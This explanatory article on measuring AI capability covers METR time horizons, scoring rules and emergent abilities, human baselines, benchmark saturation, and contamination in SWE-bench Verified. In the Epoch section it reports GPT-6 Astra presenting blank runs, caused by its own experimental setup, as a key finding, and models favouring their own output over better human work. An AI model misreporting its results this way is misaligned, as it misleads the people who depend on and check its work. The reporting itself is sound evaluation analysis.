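Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is higher for more able agents, and β is how much the left-hand side falls each time *t* doubles. This is the logistic formula from item response theory rearranged, with log time in place of difficulty. The left-hand side is zero when *p* is 50 per cent, so the horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

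The other reliability levels depend on the slope. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes, and the curve has a slope of 0.6 on the natural logarithm of time, or about 0.42 per doubling. Then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.6 × ln(60 / *t*)

For 80 per cent success the left-hand side is ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so 60/*t* is e^2.31, which is about 10, and *t* is about 6 minutes. The same calculation gives the horizon for any other success rate.

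| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 seconds |

A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that this agent can be trusted with an hour's work. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

Real curves have been somewhat steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to METR's report as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a slope of about 0.8. Two models can also swap places when the required success rate changes. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 held the record at 50 per cent with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 with 1 hour 32 minutes, but at 80 per cent o3 shared the record with Claude Opus 4, at 20 minutes.

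A 50 per cent horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of succeeding on each task. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

### How long the horizons are now

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further METR update, published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimated that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, had horizons of about a working week and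 that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR had few long tasks. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31. None took more than 30 hours, so the top of the interval, 66 hours, is far beyond anything METR had tested. Long tasks are also more likely to have an expert's guess in place of a measured human time. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection, and the November update added much longer tasks.

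The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. If an agent fails a few one-minute tasks that it should find trivial, the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent horizon. METR (2026) found, in a note on its modelling choices, that other reasonable curves would cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent because the model had done so well on one group of them.

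Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relation from the data instead, and their estimate predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's formula. Difficulty for AI systems rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

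The estimated rate of growth is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. This is expected because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. One exception would be if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

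A time horizon also depends on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week applies to an agent that can reason at length and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model on a different set of tasks, without letting it write out any reasoning, and estimated that its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

Horizons and the Epoch index agree quite well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) converts an ability *C* on their scale into a horizon in minutes. It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's measurements. But the formula magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.1 in the ability changes the horizon by about 45 per cent.

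Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had derived from the index with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times start with no knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the code well would finish the same task sooner, so the task would count as shorter if METR timed that employee instead. Even so, it is hard to explain a 33-fold gap that way alone. The gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a machine.

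METR's November update addressed part of the problem by including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When every step has to be right

Many tasks have several steps, so a developer must decide how to score an answer that is mostly right. Exact match gives a mark only if the whole answer agrees with the key, while partial credit gives a share of the mark for the parts that are right. If the answer to a sum is 5,789 and the model writes 5,779, it gets nothing under exact match but three-quarters of a mark if the developer scores each digit.

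Suppose a task has 30 steps, and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. Under exact match, the model must get every step right, so its chance of success is the per-step chance multiplied by itself across all 30 steps. The chance of getting through a long imitation game without a slip is calculated the same way.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average, out of 30 | Whole answers right |
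|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 55% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

If four successive versions of a model have per-step accuracies of 80, 90, 95 and 98 per cent, a chart of those accuracies rises gently and levels off. A chart of how often the same models get the whole answer right stays near zero for the first two versions, then jumps to 55 per cent.

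This arithmetic became important in a dispute about emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used that name for abilities that are missing in small language models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Their many examples included multi-digit arithmetic. The idea worried AI safety researchers, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

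Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, ability seemed to appear abruptly. When they instead counted how many pieces of each answer had to change to make it correct, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that over 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence involved either exact match or a multiple-choice mark. They also produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsh enough score.

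Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would get about one whole answer in 800 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test nearly nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used more questions, they found that the smaller models had been doing better than chance all along.

Wei replied that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and 37 is little use to them, though it is close. This is a fair defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but if per-step accuracy rises smoothly, a developer who tracks it can still predict the jump in fully correct answers.

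Other evidence suggests that scoring explains only some of the leaps. In 2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by their pretraining loss. On some benchmarks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scores. As noted earlier, though, turning probabilities into marks does hide steady progress on multiple-choice tests. A sudden rise on an exact-match benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but much stronger evidence if the rise remains under a finer score.

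Lewis's objection also applies to both sides of this dispute. A curve can look smooth when scored by steps and sudden when scored by whole answers. Neither shape is the true one, because each depends on the choice of scale. Researchers can still settle whether people could have predicted the later scores from the earlier ones.

The same arithmetic suggests why time horizons might keep doubling. If an agent has a small, constant chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by that chance. With a 2 per cent chance it manages 34 steps, and with a 1 per cent chance 69. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so halving it at regular intervals would produce the exponential growth that METR observed. The model is too simple, though, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and agents sometimes recover from their mistakes.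 It implies that an 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent one, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth.

### Marks for being right every time

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, argue for strict scoring. A model that is 97.8 per cent accurate fails about 22 of every thousand routine jobs, and the user may have no way of knowing which ones. Their benchmark consists of easy questions that language models sometimes get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues began with questions that at least one leading model had failed in one of four tries, and wrote close variants of each. They then dropped a group if fewer than three out of four people had solved its starting question, checked the rest for ambiguity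 and errors, and cut each remaining group to four questions.

Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. The single-try score is the average of all these marks. The strict score is the chance that all sixteen answers would be right if a model had four tries at each of the four questions in a group. A question that a model gets right five times out of six has a single-try score of 0.83. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six tries leave out the wrong answer, so the question's strict score is 0.33. The group's strict score is then at most 0.33, even if the model gets the other three questions right every time.

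| Model | Single try | All sixteen tries right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. Under the most lenient rule, where one right answer in sixteen tries is enough, every model scored at least 98.5 per cent, so the rule was useless for telling them apart.

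The strict score separates Opus 5.5 from GPT-6.2 Astra more clearly than the single-try score does, even though its margins of error are larger. Opus 5.5 trails by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Based on the published intervals, the first gap is about 2.2 times the combined margin of error and the second about 3.4 times. The strict score probably separates them better because it uses information about consistency that the average discards. It still doesn't clearly separate the two best models, whose 5.5-point difference is within the margin of error.

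The results also test the assumption that failures are independent. On average, Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8 per cent of questions. If failures on the four variants in a group were independent, it would get all four variants right 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent, of the time. The actual figure was 80.5 per cent. For the twelve best models, the difference was between 1.9 and 7.8 points. Multiplying the chances is therefore a fairly good approximation here, which lends some support to the 30-step table.

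Kelly and colleagues call the strict score a measure of reliability, but about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries. A model that always miscounts the mugs is consistent, in a sense, and needs better vision more than greater consistency. Refusals also lower the score. Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6 per cent of tries, but those refusals cut its strict score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent.

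A strict score can show developers gains that a lenient one misses. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned for longer before answering, its strict score rose from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent, while the chance of at least one right answer in sixteen stayed close to 100. The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the kind of question. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low effort lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Strict scoring would have been much less useful a few years earlier, when most models would have scored near zero, as they do in the upper rows of the 30-step table. A developer whose model scores near zero needs a measure that gives partial credit.

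There is no human result to compare with the strict score. Four people tried each starting question once, using only pen and paper. They were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the questions that stayed in the benchmark, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed the questions that people most often missed. Twelve of the models had higher single-try scores. Asking the same people the same questions again would prove little, because people remember their answers.

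## Comparing machine scores with human performance

Researchers often combine a machine's score and the human baseline into one number. That number can change a great deal if a different group of people takes the test, even though the machine's answers stay the same.

### Subtracting the guesses

Suppose people average 90 per cent on a four-choice test and a machine gets 82. Dividing 82 by 90 gives 91 per cent, which flatters the machine. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 25 per cent, and the same division would make the guesser look 28 per cent as good as a person. The normalised score avoids this by subtracting the guessing score from both sides:

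normalised score = (machine − chance) / (human − chance)

In the example, the score is (82 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 57/65, which is about 88 per cent. Guessing gives a score of 0, matching people gives 100, and beating people gives more than 100. A score near 100 can still mislead, since this machine makes 18 mistakes for every 10 that people make.

The formula also works for tests with no maximum score, such as video games. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind tested a learning program on 49 Atari games, using random play for the chance score and a professional games tester for the human score. The program scored 2,539 per cent on Video Pinball and 0 per cent on Montezuma's Revenge. The average of those two is about 1,270 per cent, which is far from either score, so researchers often report the median across all the games.

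### Choices that move the baseline

The choice of people can affect a machine's normalised score more than the choice of machine. GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions from 2023, has two human baselines. People with a doctorate in the subject, or studying for one, got 65 per cent. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. GPT-4 got 39 per cent. After subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing, its normalised score was 156 per cent against the non-experts (14/9) and 35 per cent against the experts (14/40).

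The human score also depends on how researchers summarise the group's results. Suppose people average 80 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five people would probably score about 86, and the best of a hundred about 92. A majority vote among three people who are each right 80 per cent of the time would be right about 90 per cent of the time, if their mistakes were independent. Researchers could reasonably report any of these figures as "human performance".

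Small groups also make the baseline uncertain. If only five people took the first four-choice test, and their scores averaged 90 with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95 per cent interval for that average would run from about 83 to 97. The machine's normalised score could then lie anywhere between 79 and 98 per cent, before allowing for uncertainty in its own result.

Time, tools and pay affect how well people do. Participants have more reason to persevere with a hard question if they get a bonus for each right answer than if they get a flat fee. People may have a search engine, a calculator or only pen and paper, and the machine may have different tools. Readers can allow for these conditions only if the developers report them, which they rarely do.

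*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for its participants and another stated the screen resolution. These are serious omissions for visual tests, because people miss details when they look at a picture briefly or on a small screen.

Weak human baselines have led to strong claims about machine performance. In January 2021 a Microsoft language model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where the human baseline was 89.8. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined claims of this kind and found that people had often answered only a small part of a test while the machines answered all of it. Some answer keys contained errors, and many reports included little information about who the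 participants were or what they were paid. A half-point lead means very little under those conditions. This criticism applies to the evidence available at the time and does not show that today's models are worse than people at the same tasks.

In 2025 Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in general and used it to review 115 existing studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, another 2025 checklist, covers only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It asks developers to state how many people took part, how they did, and how their conditions differed from the machine's. It also asks them to justify reporting anything other than the average, such as the best participant's score. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

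### Four ways to use people as a yardstick

Current benchmarks use people in different ways. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle contests for AI systems, measures how efficiently people and machines learn unfamiliar games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) compares machines' work with that of paid freelancers. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own employees do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models one ability at a time.

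| Yardstick | Human comparison | What a score of 100% requires |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The median first-time player among those who finished the level | Finishing every level about as efficiently |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelancer who did the project for money | Work at least as good on every project |
| Epoch staff tasks | An Epoch employee | Meeting every item on the marking scheme |
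| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Matching that adult on all ten abilities |

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Its third edition, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. Each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 that the organisers keep for their own tests and 55 reserved for competitions.

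The score measures efficiency as well as success. A player has to explore before they can carry out a plan, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions spent on both. For each level that the machine finishes,

level score = (human actions / machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the machine takes 40, it scores 0.25. The game score is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero.

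If a machine finishes the first three levels of a five-level game with scores of 1, 0.25 and 1.15, its weighted total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15 = 4.95 out of a possible 15, or 33 per cent. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which here is 6/15, or 40 per cent. A machine can therefore make up for slowness on one level with efficiency on another, but it can't make up for unfinished levels this way.

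ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline from tests of about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a tougher standard than the median performance of everyone who tried, because it excludes people who gave up. If 100 people try a level and 40 finish it, the median finisher has done better than about 80 of the 100.

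The pay may have had the opposite effect. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, so some may have experimented more freely than they would have if each action had reduced their pay. Small changes in the baseline matter because the formula squares the ratio. Raising the baseline from 20 actions to 22 would raise a machine's level score by 21 per cent, unless the machine had already reached the cap.

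GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the organisers' 55 games with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and stores information between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes that the model writes down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses conversations that grow too long for the model to process. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

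OpenAI had complained about this in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, although no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of early December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
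|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking two moves ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human participant had. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since every model gets the same treatment. The foundation now reports both. It also tested Astra in a third set-up that let the model write and run its own code, but treated those results separately because the human participants had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

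The best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as the typical successful player, by the test's own measure. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The models were still much more expensive, however. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a participant cost $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

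ARC Prize does not call the result proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. A fourth edition, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

### Doing paid work

Instead of games, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the work the freelancer delivered. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, freelancers assembled the projects, and reviewers checked them for missing material and removed identifying details. Human raters open the machine's files in a web viewer and compare them with the freelancer's.

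Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the raters judge the machine's work to be at least as good as the person's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Mazeika and colleagues judged 45.6 per cent of the failures to be below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent to be incomplete. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

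Luck typically moves a rate near 41 per cent on 240 projects by about 3 points, so both the rise over the year and Fable's lead are real. A doubled rate doesn't make a model twice as useful, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A benchmark made of whole professional projects magnifies an advantage on such tasks.

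A human freelancer would not score 100 per cent on this scale, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not mean 41 per cent of the way to human performance. If a second professional of equal skill redid every project and raters never called a tie, they would prefer the new version about half the time. Ties count in the newcomer's favour, so the human score would be somewhat higher than 50 per cent, depending on how readily raters declared a tie, but it may still be well below 100.

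The RLI is also less objective than a test with an answer key, because its scores depend on raters' opinions of work such as a floor plan or an animation. The imitation game has the same problem, but it is milder in the RLI. Raters can see the professional's work and are judging quality, so passing as human doesn't help a machine's score.

### Doing Epoch's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round of a study in which Epoch AI marked models by the standards it applies to its staff. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that round tested six models on 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a list of requirements, and a model's mark is the share it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65 per cent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged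 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. No model met the employee standard on any task in either round.

Both results can be true because only a full mark means that a task can be handed over. Hong and colleagues count a 65 per cent score as a failed task, since an employee who submitted the same work would have to revise it. Some requirements are also harder than others. Models could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a clean one.

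Some of the failure comes from how the test's tasks are chosen. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the organisers drop tasks that machines have mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones that machines fail, and the finding that "no task met the standard" will stay true for longer than it should. Dropping those tasks is sensible for an organisation that wants to know what its staff still have to do, but it makes the finding a poor measure of progress. The sample is also small and comes from one research group whose work may be unusually open-ended.

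Hong found in November that two Claude models had reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a lower standard than the one for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to keep human graders for the time being.

### Uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results and that most modern IQ tests follow. They tested models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and added up the scores.

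| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the table is more useful for its pattern of scores than as a guide to current models. The total of 57 per cent is a poor guide to GPT-5's performance on nearly all of the ten abilities. GPT-5 matched the educated adult in mathematics and writing but could not store lasting memories. An educated adult with that profile would need constant care, and it would be misleading to describe them as 57 per cent of a healthy person.

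Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term memory would get 9 points for speed, although it could not learn anything from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise low scores on individual abilities. Suppose a system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three abilities. The ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 46. The harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/100, 1/100 and 1/10, is 25. Combining a range of such averages, from lenient to strict, lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to about 24.

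Which average to use depends on what the machine has to do. The ordinary average assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That is roughly true of a machine that answers questions but false of one that has to run a project for months, so the strict average suits the second case. Psychologists can use a single IQ score for people because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others, so the total loses fairly little information. Machines don't follow that pattern, so a single total loses a lot of information about them.

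Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", and it has persisted despite enormous progress. In the same month that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, Kelly and colleagues published their collection of easy questions that leading models sometimes get wrong, mostly because of visual errors. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thought the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. The results of the four yardsticks fit that description. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scores 81 per cent on unfamiliar games, and it equals a paid freelancer on 41 per cent of projects, but it can't yet take over any of the tasks in Epoch's test. "Human level" could be a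 fair summary of the games result, but it would be badly misleading for Epoch's test.

Even the standard of a "well-educated adult" is less definite than it sounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for naming its human group precisely, but notes that it leaves open whether a model must show an ability unprompted or only when asked.

### Does a human yardstick bring back the Turing Test?

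Critics of the imitation game objected to judging machines by their likeness to people. All four of these measures depend on people, so researchers may seem to be repeating that mistake with better calculations.

Defenders of human baselines usually argue that a baseline marks a point on a scale and doesn't require machines to resemble people. Daniel Fahrenheit used human body temperature as one of the fixed points of his thermometer, which can also measure the temperature of an oven. The scoring rules support this argument. In the imitation game, a machine that adds too quickly reveals that it is a machine, but ARC-AGI-3 gives a bonus to a machine that solves a level in half the usual number of actions. A freelance project counts as automated whether or not the machine worked the way a person would.

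The reply addresses the objection about imitation, but people still strongly influence which questions the tests include. ARC Prize adjusts its games so that people can solve them all, because it wants to find what people can do and machines can't. Such a test can show machines catching up, but it can't reveal abilities that people lack. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come from differences between people, so the list could not include a skill that no human has. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's warning that IQ tests are not for machines also applies here.

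The scales also stop near human level. Each ability in *A Definition of AGI* is worth at most 10 points, ARC-AGI-3 caps its bonus at 15 per cent a level, and a freelance project counts the same whether the machine matches the freelancer or does far better. Such scales are reasonable for testing whether a machine can do a person's job. They are much less useful for the limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November on how far AI may go beyond people, because a machine that has passed human level gets almost the same score however far past it has gone.

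## How graded benchmarks go wrong

Test designers set a cap near human level deliberately, but benchmarks more often lose their value in ways that nobody intended. In 2026 this happened to the best-known tests of AI mathematics and AI programming, for different reasons.

### No room left at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, was supposed to take years to saturate. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and guessed that the best score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was actually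 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

A model that scores 94 per cent on 300 problems misses 18. A successor that makes half as many mistakes scores 97, a gain of three points. Luck typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 1.7 points, so even this large an improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck. For a model at 50 per cent, halving the mistakes would add 25 points.

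Some of the rise to 94 per cent may have come from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the count rose after people checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which is 42 per cent of the original 350. A model that solves a problem gets no mark if the answer key is wrong, so the errors had probably lowered scores. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath, and some of the rest may have been out of reach only because the answer keys were wrong.

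Harder questions, the obvious remedy, are running out. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by Greg Burnham that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and human experts who can do better than the machines.

In September Epoch gave up the fourth with FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. The benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors, and there were no answers to leak when it was released. But a mistake in the formal statement of a problem could let a system prove something much easier than what Erdős asked. Solutions can also leak once someone finds them, and a system that gets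 most of the way to a proof scores nothing.

### Remembered answers and broken items

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

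The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first and then more slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked whether the models or the test had reached a limit. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

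The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case the hidden tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a good solution that used another name failed. In other cases the tests checked for features the description hadn't mentioned. One report described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

Those 82 problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark. A programmer who did exactly what each report asked could therefore have expected to score at most about 84 per cent, and the best models already scored 81. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors.

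OpenAI also found contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the report did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added an option by that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it wasn't giving them away. All three questioned models could reproduce either the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem when given only its identification number.

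The 31 problems were worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the gain over the previous six months. Older models may have remembered some of the same answers, so the gain wasn't necessarily all memory. But the two faults make each other worse, because a problem whose tests require an unstated function name is nearly impossible for a model that works from the report and easy for one that has seen the fix.

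### Three attempts at a cure

A model can remember an answer from training or find it during the test. Epoch prevents the second by cutting off internet access and deleting each project's history after the date of the report, because the later history contains the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Even with the history deleted, a model can still use answers it remembers from training.

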